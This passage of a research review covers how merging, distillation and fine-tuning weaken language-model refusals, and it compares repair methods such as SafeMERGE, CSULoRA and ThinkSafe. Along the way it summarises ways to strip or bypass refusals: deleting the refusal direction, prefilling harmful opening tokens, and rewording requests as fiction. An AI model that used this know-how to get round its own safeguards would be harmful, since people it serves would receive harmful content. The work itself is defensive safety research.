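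Scrambling the data often helps but isn't reliable protection. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the signal in earlier experiments, and attributes this to the signal having no ordinary meaning. However, when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, matching only how often the teacher used each number, Pythia students still showed 40 to 92% of the original effect, and OLMo students showed 5 to 36%.

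Skills, as well as preferences, can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher trained to count letters in lists of words, which it did correctly 95.2% of the time. Training a student on this teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. The student could already count letters correctly some of the time, so the training seems to have strengthened an existing ability. A safety-trained student can already refuse requests, so a similar experiment could measure whether training on a teacher's unrelated answers strengthens or weakens that ability.

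### Distillation without permission

A developer can also train a student on a commercial model's answers without the owner's permission. The owner has a commercial reason to warn that such copies lack the original's safeguards, so that warning needs evidence beyond the owner's word. The training calculation is the same with or without permission, but the choice of questions may differ, since someone who wants a rival's coding ability has little reason to collect its refusals.

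An unauthorised copy may have started from a plain pretrained model with no refusals to lose, as most of DeepSeek's students did. Measuring how often the finished copy complies with harmful requests can't show whether it lost its refusals or never had any. Comparing it with the teacher can't show this either, because the teacher's safeguards may include filters outside the model, which training on the teacher's answers can't copy.

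## Why an added component erodes safety or leaves it intact

Merging a maths adapter into Qwen left its refusals roughly unchanged, while merging a donor trained to comply removed many of them. One possible explanation is that a model's refusals depend on only a few directions in weight space, which has one dimension for each weight. Adding a skill whose task vector points in other directions would then leave the refusals intact.

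### The safety subspace and overlap

Those few directions make up the safety subspace, S. To see how much of a task vector τ lies in S, split it into a part inside S, written P_S τ, and a part at right angles to S. The overlap is

overlap = ‖P_S τ‖² ÷ ‖τ‖²

where ‖ ‖ means length. It runs from 0, when the vector lies wholly outside S, to 1, when it lies wholly inside. Take a model with two weights, let S be the first axis, and let τ = (3, 4). The part inside S is (3, 0), so the overlap is 3² ÷ (3² + 4²) = 9 ÷ 25 = 0.36. The vector (6, 8) has the same overlap, so the measure ignores size. It also ignores sign. A donor with τ = (−3, 4) scores 0.36 too, although it moves the model the opposite way along S.

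To find S for SkillSafe-Bench, Ma and colleagues took each recipient's weights and subtracted those of a public copy whose developer had deleted the direction associated with refusing. For each weight matrix, they kept the eight largest directions of the difference. As a check, they deleted only the largest direction from Qwen. Harmful compliance rose from 20% to 64%, while scores in school maths and general knowledge fell by one point each. Qwen's refusals therefore depend on S, while its other abilities hardly do.

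In August 2026 the team reported overlaps of 0.0011 or 0.0012 for five Qwen skill adapters (maths, code, medicine, finance and law), compared with 0.993 for the donor with refusal removed. The donor's overlap is high partly by construction, because that donor came from the same developer and the same recipe as the model that defines S.

The low figures are more informative, but they are less remarkable than they look, because a random change would overlap with S about as much as the skills do. A random vector's average overlap with S is the number of directions in S divided by the number of dimensions. For eight directions in a matrix with 4,096 rows, that is 8 ÷ 4,096, or about 0.002.

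The coding adapter was a fair test of the idea because it was not used to build S. Its low overlap predicts little damage, and the merged model did stay close to Qwen. Even under adaptive search, it answered 50% of harmful requests, compared with 48% before the merge.

### Where overlap fails

Other donors eroded safety despite low overlap, contrary to the rule. The adapter trained on Alpaca's general instructions had an overlap of 0.034, and merging it raised harmful compliance from 20% to 28%. The donor fine-tuned to comply had an overlap of 0.001, the same as the maths donor, and merging it raised the rate from 20% to 47%.

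That second donor's task vector was also short, 12% as long as the vector used to define S, so its part inside S was about √0.001 × 12%, or 0.4%, of that vector's length. Such a small movement along S can hardly explain the damage, so the fine-tuning must have weakened refusals in some other way.

Ma and colleagues also compared six public "uncensored" versions of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | Overlap with S | Own harmful-compliance rate |
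|---|---|---|
| Same recipe as the model that defines S | 0.99 | 61% |
| Second developer's edit, version 1 | 0.003 | 21% |
| Second developer's edit, version 2 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Third developer's model, version 1.0 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Third developer's model, version 1.1 | 0.002 | 42% |
| Fine-tuned to comply | 0.001 | 63% |

Five of the six answer many harmful requests, and their overlaps cover almost the whole range, so no overlap threshold separates them from the harmless one, the second developer's version 1. The size of the weight change doesn't separate them either, because the harmless version changed the weights about eight times as much as the one fine-tuned to comply.

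A low overlap shows only that a donor doesn't repeat the particular edit that defines S. The donor may still be unsafe to merge, because other weight changes can also erode safety. This S is especially narrow because the edit behind it deletes a single direction, and the resulting weight difference is almost one-dimensional in each matrix.

A broader S has the opposite problem. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) built theirs from the whole difference between the pretrained and chat versions of five Llama and Qwen models, and tried a second version based on fine-tuning with safe answers. They then trained the models further on either maths problems or harmful answers. About the same share of the changes fell inside S in both cases. Keeping only that share preserved more of the improvement in maths, and more of the increase in harmful answers,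 than keeping an equally large random part.

In another test, 20% of the training examples were harmful and the rest were maths. Removing the part of the update inside S made the model less harmful, but it also reduced maths performance by a comparable amount. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions matter for learning in general and aren't specific to safety. A developer who screened donors with the narrow S would miss some dangerous ones, and one who used the broad S would flag useful ones.

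Changes to a model's activations can affect each other even when they are at right angles. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that deleting one refusal direction changed how strongly another, at right angles to it, appeared in later layers. This can happen because a network's layers transform and recombine what they receive.

### How size can matter when directions don't conflict

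When Choudhary and colleagues merged a Gemma model trained to refuse with one trained to grade harm, most of the refusals survived but the ability to recognise degrees of harm did not. The two task vectors were almost at right angles rather than opposed, with a cosine similarity of 0.011. The refusal vector was longer, measuring 0.84 to 1.41 in each layer, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading vector.

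Two vectors can be at right angles and still change individual weights in opposite directions. Suppose the refusal vector is (4, 4) and the grading vector is (1, −1). They are at right angles because 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0, but their changes to the second weight have opposite signs. Averaging them gives (2.5, 1.5), which contains half of each vector. TIES keeps only the larger change at the second weight and gives (2.5, 4). The dot product of this result with the grading vector is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, so the merge has moved slightly against grading. In the real merges, TIES kept the refusal update in 73.5% of the sign conflicts. The TIES merge graded only 0.6% of prompts correctly, compared with 12.7% for linear averaging.

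This doesn't explain why averaging also failed, since averaging keeps half of each vector whatever their sizes. The likely reason is that the two behaviours compete for the same output. The model has to begin its response to a harmful medical prompt with either a refusal or a grade. If the refusal update adds 4 to the score for refusing and the grading update adds 1 to the score for grading, halving both leaves 2 and 0.5, so the model still refuses.

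The results fit this account. With four grades to choose from, random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so a model that scores below 13% is probably often not giving a grade at all. The merged models still relied on 49 to 65% of the attention heads (the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier text) that the grading model needed, so much of the machinery for grading was still in use even though it no longer reliably produced grades.

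The evidence that the size of the weight changes caused the loss of grading ability is incomplete. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on as few examples as the grading model, large weight changes became about 40 times rarer, but grading accuracy still didn't exceed 10.5% with averaging, SLERP or TIES. Only DARE-TIES did better, reaching 20%, and that merged model lost most of its refusals. The team suggests repeating the merges with both vectors scaled to the same length. A simpler control would add half of the grading vector to the original Gemma, with no refusal vector. If that model couldn't grade either, the loss could be explained without competition from refusals.

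The same competition could weaken safety if a large skill update outweighs a small safety update, though these merges used only one model, with one billion parameters.

### Shallow alignment

If behaviours compete for the output, the start of an answer matters most, because the rest has to follow from it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the probabilities that the chat and pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B assign to each token of harmful answers. The probabilities differed far more over the first few tokens than later. Llama 2-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues call this concentration of safety training's effect in the first few tokens "shallow safety alignment".

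Experiments tested this idea by fixing the first words of the model's answers. The pretrained Llama 2, which had no safety training, complied with 68.6% of harmful requests. Starting its answers with a refusal phrase cut that rate to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Starting Llama 2-Chat's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate from near zero to 42.1%, and using the first ten tokens raised it to 51.5%.

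Ordinary safety training makes this outcome likely. People who write example answers for training don't start explaining how to build a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses immediately almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow.

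A safety-trained model can apparently still detect harm partway through an answer, but this has little effect on what it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the markers that normally open an assistant's turn, inserted them partway through an answer, and examined the model's activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless content more clearly as the answer went on.

#### What this predicts for composites

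If refusals depend on the first few tokens of an answer, training on a harmless skill could weaken them by changing how answers begin. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on three harmless tasks. Harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on dialogue summaries, 15.4% after database queries and 3.3% after school maths. When they restricted changes to the first five tokens much more tightly than changes to later ones, the rates stayed between 2.0% and 3.2%, and the model kept most of its gains on the tasks. This is good evidence that refusals can fail in this way, but the explanation is weaker at predicting which recipient models will lose them, since Gemma's rate never rose above 2.9% even without the restriction.

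If a composite has lost its refusals but still recognizes harm, it should also be easy to repair. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this after ordinary fine-tuning. Training aligned models on 100 harmless examples raised harmful compliance to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on a science test fell by only about 10%. Starting the answers with a fixed refusal phrase then reduced harmful compliance by 50% without further training.

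Guo and colleagues also tracked the scores for refusing and complying across the model's layers just before it wrote its first token. After the fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose in the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Swapping activations between the original and fine-tuned models showed that the final layers controlled whether the model refused or complied. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept a tendency to refuse but now had a stronger tendency to comply, much as the merged Gemma models had a stronger tendency to refuse than to grade.

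Their experiment also counts against the simplest geometric explanation, that training must conflict directly with safety to damage it. They compared three sets of training examples: some chosen because they pulled strongly against safety, some chosen because they didn't, and some chosen at random. All three sets did comparable damage. LoRA may be part of the reason Vishnubhotla and colleagues' skill adapters did much less harm. Guo and colleagues found that it reduces the early damage, though less so with more training data.

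If alignment is shallow, merging in a donor without refusals should help a skilled attacker less than it helps someone who simply asks, because the attacker can already get past the opening refusal. The earlier Qwen merge fits this prediction. But shallow alignment alone doesn't explain why Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-mini resisted the reworded requests so much better than Qwen and Gemma did.

### How far this applies to distillation

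The task vector exists before a merge, so a developer can measure its overlap with S and decide whether to use it. In distillation, the student's weight changes depend on the whole course of training, so a developer can compute them only afterwards, by subtracting the old weights from the new ones. By then it is just as easy to test the student's refusals directly. There seems to be no published measurement of overlap in a distilled student.

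Checking the direction at the start of training may not help. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that training can begin at right angles to the safety subspace and then curve into it. In a simplified example, let x be movement along the skill direction, y movement along the safety direction, and let training lower

loss = −x − cxy

where c is some positive number. At the start, x and y are both zero, and the steepest way down is entirely along x. But once x has grown, increasing y lowers the loss as well. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about ct² ÷ 2. If the damage to refusals grows with the square of y, it grows with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Refusals could therefore look unaffected early on and then deteriorate quickly.

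Springer and colleagues prove that this must happen early in training if refusals depend on a few sensitive directions and the new task has this kind of curvature. They didn't measure the curvature in real models because it takes too much computation, so their work doesn't show how often the conditions hold.

One score tested as a warning sign combines the size of an update with how far it moves the model along sensitive directions. When all the weights of two small models were trained, the score was higher for harmful examples and bad medical or financial advice than for most harmless data. However, it didn't single out a set of Alpaca examples known to weaken refusals, and with LoRA it didn't clearly track harm. Since many developers distil with LoRA, the score isn't yet a reliable warning for them.

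Shallow alignment applies more directly to distillation, because training on a teacher's answers changes the student's probabilities for the opening words. This might help explain why Budathoki and colleagues' students usually lost more refusals in chat format, where the teacher's answers start at the same marker as the student's refusals would, but it doesn't explain why Gemma lost so few refusals when only the student used that format.

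Distilling from a reasoning teacher could also weaken refusals, because the teacher's answers begin with a chain of thought, and a student that copies them no longer begins at the point where it learned to refuse. This is still a guess, since Qi and colleagues studied ordinary chat models. Researchers could test it by giving a distilled student a refusal phrase either before its reasoning or just before its final answer, and comparing how many harmful requests it then answers.

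## Methods that protect or restore safety during composition

A composite may refuse harmful requests because its refusals survived the addition of a new skill, as Qwen's did after Ma and colleagues merged in a maths adapter, or because a developer noticed damage and repaired it. Suppose a recipient answers 5% of harmful requests, the composite answers 30%, and a repair brings that down to 6%. The rise to 30% shows how well the original safety training held up, while the fall to 6% shows that a developer who tests for the damage can fix it, usually with help from the original chat model. Nearly all the results below are for repairs. The methods differ mainly in whether they need only model weights, a second model that supplies the safety, or further training.

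### Methods that need only the weights

The simplest repair is to average the fine-tuned model with the chat model it came from. As with any donor made from the recipient, this is the same as adding the donor's task vector to the recipient at a coefficient λ. Averaging therefore adds no safety of its own. It shrinks all the changes from fine-tuning by the same factor, which helps only if this weakens the harm more than the skill.

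*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* found that this is often true. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four harmless tasks with LoRA and chose λ by the task score on held-out examples. The harm figures below give the percentage of 330 harmful instructions that the model followed.

| Task | Skill: original | Fine-tuned | Averaged | Harm: original | Fine-tuned | Averaged |
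|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 1.2 | 14.8 | 6.4 |
| Medical advice | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.2 | 38.9 | 4.1 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Using software tools | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The averaged models kept all of the measured gain in skill and lost most of the added harm, though they still followed two to five times as many harmful instructions as the original model. The best results came with λ at about 0.5 to 0.6. The medical score measures similarity to reference answers, so it is weak evidence of whether the advice is right.

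Other merging methods did much worse on the medical model, with SLERP leaving harm at 24.3% and DARE at 23.4%. The SLERP figure is hard to explain, because SLERP between two closely related models is almost the same calculation as a linear average. A different choice of λ could account for some of the gap, but harm also reportedly rose faster with λ under SLERP.

Averaging also helps some models far more than others. On Gemma-2B, fine-tuning raised harm from 3.0% to 7.0%, and averaging lowered it only to 4.6%. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of averaging as a baseline on Qwen2.5-7B, where it did worse. It removed about half of the added harm and lost about half of the model's gain in maths.

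#### Projecting the update

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's and treats the resulting directions as the ones that alignment uses. It changes the adapter only in layers where the adapter's update points too far from those directions, and there it keeps only the part of the update that lies along them.

SubSafe-Merge, proposed by Ma and colleagues, removes the part of the task vector inside the safety subspace S, which Safe LoRA keeps. In the earlier two-weight example, where the task vector is (3, 4) and S is the first axis, Safe LoRA's approach would keep (3, 0) and SubSafe-Merge's would keep (0, 4).

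Both can be reasonable because they define the directions differently. Safe LoRA uses the full difference between the chat model and the pretrained one, and assumes that movement along those directions is compatible with alignment. SubSafe-Merge uses the difference between the chat model and a copy with its refusals removed, and assumes that movement along those directions does damage. Neither projection takes the sign of the movement into account. Safe LoRA's rule turns an update of (−3, 4) into (−3, 0), even though the −3 moves the model the wrong way along the direction the method is meant to protect.

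CSULoRA, by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, is a softer version of Safe LoRA. An adapter's matrix takes in one list of numbers and produces another, and CSULoRA compares both sides with the alignment directions. This splits the update into four parts: one that lies along those directions on both sides, two that do so on one side only, and one that does so on neither. It leaves the first part alone and multiplies each of the others by

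1 ÷ (1 + E ÷ E_ref)

where E is the squared length of that part, and E_ref is the squared length of the first part plus 5% of the total. Suppose the four squared lengths are 1, 2, 2 and 5. Then E_ref = 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. The method multiplies the two middle parts by about 0.43 and the last by about 0.23.

The team tested both methods on the adapters described earlier, which had learned to follow detailed instructions from data that was 5% unsafe:

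| | Llama-3.2-3B: following instructions | Harmful-compliance rate | Gemma-3-4B: following instructions | Harmful-compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.6 | 2.7% | 76.5 | 2.5% |
| Adapter, no repair | 83.0 | 60.6% | 84.4 | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1% | 85.1 | 4.0% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7% | 85.8 | 1.4% |

CSULoRA reduced harmful compliance to slightly below the original models' level. It also removed about 40% of the skill gained on Llama, but none of the skill gained on Gemma. Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed completely on Llama.

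Safe LoRA may have failed because of its threshold. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the default of 0.5, and noticed that a setting of 0.35 left nearly the whole adapter untouched. Djuhera and colleagues got their best results between 0.65 and 0.75 with a closely related test, so 0.5 may have been too lenient for Llama. A developer would need to run safety tests to find that out.

It's less clear that CSULoRA succeeds because it picks out the unsafe part of the update. In the worked example, nine tenths of the update, measured by squared length, shrinks to less than half its original size, which is not so different from averaging. Ponkshe and colleagues found that directions built from the chat and pretrained models matter for learning in general, not just for safety. The main comparison lacks a control in which the adapter is multiplied by a single number such as 0.4, which would show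 how much the choice of directions contributes.

#### Removing the part inside the safety subspace

SubSafe-Merge applies its projection before the merge:

merged weights = recipient's weights + λ × (task vector − its part inside S)

Ma and colleagues tested the projection on merges with the donor whose refusals had been deleted, at λ = 0.6. On Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary merge answered 46% of harmful requests and the projected one 18%, and both scored 0.80 on school maths. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share answered fell from 31% to 18%. On Mistral it fell from 59% to 48%, which is no better than the original Mistral. Shrinking the task vector instead worked less well, since even at λ = 0.2 Qwen still answered about 26%.

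These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the donor was a copy of Qwen without refusals and had no new skill to contribute. The original Qwen also scored 0.80 in maths. About 99.3% of the donor's task vector, by squared length, lay inside S. Removing that part leaves a vector about 8% (√0.007) as long as the original, and multiplying by 0.6 reduces that to 5%. The repaired composite is therefore almost identical to the recipient. A harder and more useful test would use a donor that had learned mathematics and also lost its refusals, and check whether the repaired merge kept only the mathematics.

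The method fails when the damage lies outside S. The donor that further training had taught to comply had an overlap of only 0.001 with S, and projection lowered the share of requests the merged model answered from 47% to 45%. Projection didn't help with the Alpaca adapter, whose merge answered 28% of requests before and 29% after. It partly repaired the merge with a donor whose overlap was 0.32, lowering the rate from 62% to 42%. Projection therefore removes the damage done by one particular way of deleting refusals, and a developer who doesn't know how a donor was made can't rely on it.

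### Methods that bring in safety from another model

RESTA, introduced by Bhardwaj, Do and Poria in 2024, adds safety as a task vector. The developer makes an unsafe copy of a model, subtracts its weights from the safe version's, and adds a share of the difference to the fine-tuned model. The method changes every layer, including those that fine-tuning did not damage. On the Llama adapter trained with unsafe examples, RESTA cut harmful compliance from 60.6% to 5.2%, but the instruction-following score fell to 66.5, well below the model's 73.6 before that training. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues added half of the vector. A smaller share might have lowered the score less while still restoring safety, since Morrison and colleagues greatly improved safety with a coefficient of about 0.24.

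SafeMERGE repairs only some of the layers:

1. Train a second copy of the chat model on safe answers to harmful prompts. Djuhera and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,500 examples and kept the copy with the lowest harm score.
2. In each layer, measure how closely the skill adapter's update lines up with the alignment directions, which come from the chat and pretrained models as in Safe LoRA.
3. Where the similarity falls below a threshold, replace the update with a weighted average of itself and the safe copy's update. Leave the other layers as they are.

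The safe copy contains nothing specific to the skill, so a developer can reuse it for any number of adapters. The merge needs no training and runs on an ordinary processor.

Djuhera and colleagues compared it with other methods after training four chat models on school maths or biomedical questions. These are the maths results for two of the models. Llama Guard 3 checked their answers to DirectHarm, a fixed set of harmful requests, and Harm is the percentage it labelled unsafe.

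| | Llama-3.1-8B: maths | Harm | Qwen2.5-7B: maths | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.8 | 11.3 | 54.6 | 14.2 |
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 78.2 | 28.3 | 77.0 | 22.1 |
| Averaging | 77.1 | 13.5 | 65.7 | 17.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9 | 15.1 | 78.1 | 19.4 |
| RESTA | 74.2 | 11.9 | 56.3 | 18.3 |
| Safety examples in the training data | 77.4 | 12.5 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 | 8.8 | 78.4 | 10.1 |

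SafeMERGE had the lowest harm and the best maths score in both models. RESTA removed nearly everything that Qwen had learned and still left it less safe than the original.

The repaired models were safer than the chat models they started from, so SafeMERGE does more than uncover refusals that had survived. The safe copy had received extra safety training, and the merge passed on some of its effect. The choice of copy may also favour over-refusal, because a model that refuses almost everything gets an excellent harm score. General-knowledge and instruction-following scores hardly changed, so the repaired models weren't refusing indiscriminately, but neither test includes harmless requests that look harmful.

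The results depended heavily on the similarity measure. When layers were picked by how far the update had moved the weights, ignoring direction, Llama's maths score fell sharply to 42.1 and harm fell only to 17.4%. Large changes apparently include much of the skill. The threshold also has to suit the model. Raising it repairs more layers and makes the model safer, but eventually reduces the skill. Replacing the weighted average with TIES worked for one model on one task and failed on the others.

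The size of the original damage is uncertain. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same kind of maths problems and saw harm rise by less than two points, compared with 17 in this study. A developer whose adapter did little harm should expect a smaller benefit from a repair, because there is less damage to undo.

#### Constraining the merge itself

AlignMerge, a method that Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, proposed, builds protection into the merge instead of repairing the result. It uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities react when someone nudges its weights. Calculated on examples of safe and unsafe behaviour, it picks out the directions in which a small change would affect alignment most. The method then looks for the merged weights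 that minimise the sum of three costs:

- the distance from the specialist models;
- the movement away from the original chat model along the sensitive directions;
- any shortfall below a minimum alignment score, squared.

With only the first penalty, the method produces an ordinary weighted average. The second penalty limits changes to sensitive weights. Suppose one specialist changes two weights by 1 each, and only the second weight is sensitive. The merge makes the full change to the first weight. For the second, let the penalty for a change of δ be 4δ². The method then minimises (δ − 1)² + 4δ², which gives δ = 0.2, a fifth of the specialist's change. The third penalty applies only when the merge's alignment score falls below a set minimum. If the original model scores 0.90 and the developer requires at least 95% of that, the minimum is 0.855. A merge that scores 0.87 has no penalty, and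 one that scores 0.84 has a penalty of 0.015² times a chosen coefficient.

For Llama-3 8B, Roy and colleagues merged the chat model with two specialists and an extra safety-tuned model. Plain averaging produced toxic outputs 22.7% of the time, compared with 11.8% for their version of SafeMERGE and 8.3% for AlignMerge. AlignMerge scored 79.6 for reasoning, between the two specialists' 79.1 and 80.3. Removing its second loss term raised its toxicity rate to 14.7%, and removing the third instead raised it to 13.9%, so both terms seem to reduce toxicity.

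Some of this safety also came from the safety-tuned model, which had a toxicity rate of 6.1%, against 18.4% for the original chat model. The merged model's rate was much closer to that of the safety-tuned model. The budget is a soft limit, and violations still appeared in 3.2% of checks.

The alignment score needs some caution. It measures how cleanly a model's activations separate safe from unsafe cases, and AlignMerge uses it both to guide the merge and to judge the outcome. Work on shallow alignment suggests that a fine-tuned model can still recognise harm after it has stopped refusing, so a merge could stay within this budget and still lose refusals. The toxicity figures are better evidence because they are based on the models' written outputs. The name of one baseline, MergeAlign, is also confusing. Roy and colleagues credit it to Hammoud's team and describe a coefficient search with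 synthetic safety data, whereas the earlier method of that name adds domain and alignment vectors at full strength.

### Methods that need further training

A developer can avoid much of the need for these methods by mixing safety examples into the skill data from the start. In the SafeMERGE comparison, this approach came second overall to SafeMERGE, which had lower harm in seven of the eight combinations of model and task, tied in the other, and had slightly better skill in all eight. The differences in harm were mostly between two and six points, which is small compared with the harm that either method prevented. Mixing failed in one case, Llama-2 trained on biomedical questions, where harm was 12.2% with the safety examples and 12.5% without them. SafeMERGE reduced it to 8.1%.

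The earlier three-skill experiment by Morrison and colleagues gives a different reason to prefer merging to mixed data. Retraining on all the data together scored higher on safety than merging, but the retrained model refused far more harmless prompts. A reader who compared only harm scores would have chosen the retrained model, which was the wrong choice for most users. Neither study settles whether merging or mixing is better in general, because the result depends on which safety examples are used and how many.

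Reasoning models pose an extra problem, because ordinary safety examples contain no chain of thought. Training on short refusals can teach the model to skip its reasoning, and training on a larger teacher's reasoning can replace the model's own way of solving problems with one that suits it less. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, have the student write the safety data itself:

1. Take a harmful prompt and put an instruction in front of it, saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. The student reasons about the request and usually declines.
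2. Collect the student's ordinary answers to harmless prompts, without the instruction.
3. Discard any answer that Llama Guard 3 labels unsafe.
4. Train the student on what remains, with the extra instruction removed, so that it learns to refuse without being told.

The rationale is that the student can still recognise harm, and the instruction brings out that ability. Lee and colleagues also show why training a model on its own answers should change it least. Suppose a student responds to a prompt with refusal A 10% of the time, refusal B 30% of the time and a harmful answer 60% of the time. Deleting the harmful answers and rescaling the rest gives 25% A and 75% B. The KL divergence of this target from the original student is log(1 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.92, the lowest possible for any target without harmful answers. A teacher that always gave refusal A would have a divergence of log(1 ÷ 0.1),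 or about 2.30.

The added instruction weakens the argument slightly because it can change the balance between A and B as well as make refusals more common. Lee and colleagues prove that their method stays closer to the student than a teacher would, but only if the change in balance is small enough. Staying close to the student also doesn't guarantee that the method preserves reasoning, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

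The next table gives the results for two small Qwen3 models, in percent. Over-refusal is the share of harmless prompts from XSTest that the model refused, and reasoning is the average score on four tests.

| | Qwen3-0.6B: HarmBench | Over-refusal | Reasoning | Qwen3-1.7B: HarmBench | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4 | 5.2 | 45.0 | 52.7 | 1.2 | 64.9 |
| Trained on plain refusals | 43.9 | 83.6 | 40.6 | 38.5 | 61.6 | 64.0 |
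| Trained on a larger teacher's safety reasoning (STAR-1) | 56.6 | 22.4 | 41.7 | 37.4 | 10.8 | 65.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 40.4 | 6.4 | 44.0 | 28.7 | 2.0 | 64.4 |

On the smaller model, ThinkSafe and plain refusal training reached similar harm scores, but the model given plain refusal training refused more than four in five harmless prompts. ThinkSafe lowered reasoning scores by about one point or less. It took about a seventh as long as a reinforcement learning method that the team ran on the smaller model, because the student model generates all its training data once, before training starts.

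The method restores safety only in part. The smaller model still answered 40% of HarmBench's requests and 38% of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a set that includes attempts to get round refusals. The method relies on the student's existing ability to recognise harm, and a model with 0.6 billion parameters may not have much. Lee and colleagues also applied the method to DeepSeek's distilled students, most of which started from pretrained models and had no earlier refusals to restore.

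On-policy distillation could also use different teachers for different prompts. The original chat model could score the student's answers to harmful requests, and a specialist could score its answers to task questions, so neither teacher would have to be good at both. Prompts that belong to both groups would be a problem. If a dangerous chemistry question went to the chemistry specialist, the student would learn to answer it, and these are the questions that a newly skilled model most needs to refuse.

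### Over-refusal and adaptive tests

ThinkSafe has the best evidence on over-refusal, since Lee and colleagues measured it directly for every method they compared. The evidence for CSULoRA and SafeMERGE is only indirect. Their models didn't do badly on instruction-following tests, which they would have if they often refused harmless requests. AlignMerge's composite scored 81.5 for helpfulness, against 75.4 for the safety-tuned model merged into it, so it probably didn't fully inherit that model's habit of blanket refusal. None of this shows how the repaired models respond to legitimate requests that may sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking about lethal doses. SubSafe-Merge's composite should refuse about as many harmless requests as the original Qwen, because its weights are nearly the same.

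Ma and colleagues ran the most informative adaptive tests. They compared SubSafe-Merge with a variant of SafeMERGE that drops the donor's update wherever it lies mainly inside S, without mixing in a safe model. The donor was again the copy of Qwen with its refusals deleted. The fixed-prompt test used 400 prompts, and the other tests used 50 requests.

| | Fixed prompts | Automated search | Reworded requests | Attack over several turns |
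|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5% | 48% | 76% | 20% |
| Merge, no repair | 46.0% | 54% | 72% | 14% |
| SubSafe-Merge | 18.2% | 36% | 76% | 16% |
| SafeMERGE variant | 16.5% | 24% | 74% | not run |

Both repairs appear complete when tested with fixed prompts, but when the requests are reworded, all four models answer about three quarters of them and the repairs make no difference. The repairs restored Qwen's refusal of direct requests, which the merge had damaged, but they couldn't add a resistance to rewording that the original model never had. On Mistral, SubSafe-Merge likewise lowered the fixed-prompt rate to the original's 48% but left the rate under automated search at 66%.

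The SafeMERGE variant answered the fewest requests under automated search (24%), but Ma and colleagues don't believe this shows it is safer. It was safer than SubSafe-Merge on 12 of the 50 requests and less safe on 6, a split that chance could easily produce, and its advantage disappeared when requests were reworded. They think that removing parts of the update made the search harder to run. The multi-turn attack was too weak to tell the models apart, since the unrepaired merge answered only 14% of requests under it, compared with 46% when asked directly.

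A low adaptive score for a repaired model can therefore mean that the attack did not work properly, so it is useful to test with a second kind of attack. This need not take much compute. On the merge of Qwen with the maths adapter, two of the six rewordings accounted for nearly all of the attack's effect, and one of them, which presents the request as part of a work of fiction, alone got harmful answers to 74% of requests.

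## What these experiments can show about a sudden capability jump

A merge changes several things at once, so when a merged model gains biology knowledge and loses its refusals, the gain may have had nothing to do with the loss, even though the result looks like a small version of what Soares predicts. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* mixed chat models with their own base models, and safety scores fell even though no specialist donor was involved.

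### How a composite differs from the predicted jump

The most common problem is that the donor never had safety training. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) shows how much this can matter, using a bad trait instead of a good one. The paper used adapters trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, which had made the models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. An equal merge of the two adapters on Qwen2.5-14B kept 95% of this broad misalignment, while merging one of them with a harmless adapter of the same size kept 1%. If refusals also survive merging only when both models have them, a donor without them would weaken them even if it had learned nothing useful.

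The jump in ability is also small. Hammoud and colleagues' merged models gained four or five points on exams, and merging seems poorly suited to producing much more. Zhou and Rodolà tested merging on "activation oracles", models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. When asked for a secret word that another model was hiding, an oracle trained on two tasks together succeeded 23.7% of the time. Oracles trained on only one of the tasks succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and merges of those oracles at most 12.6%.

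To find out why, they looked for the numbers a and b that minimise

‖J − aA − bB‖²

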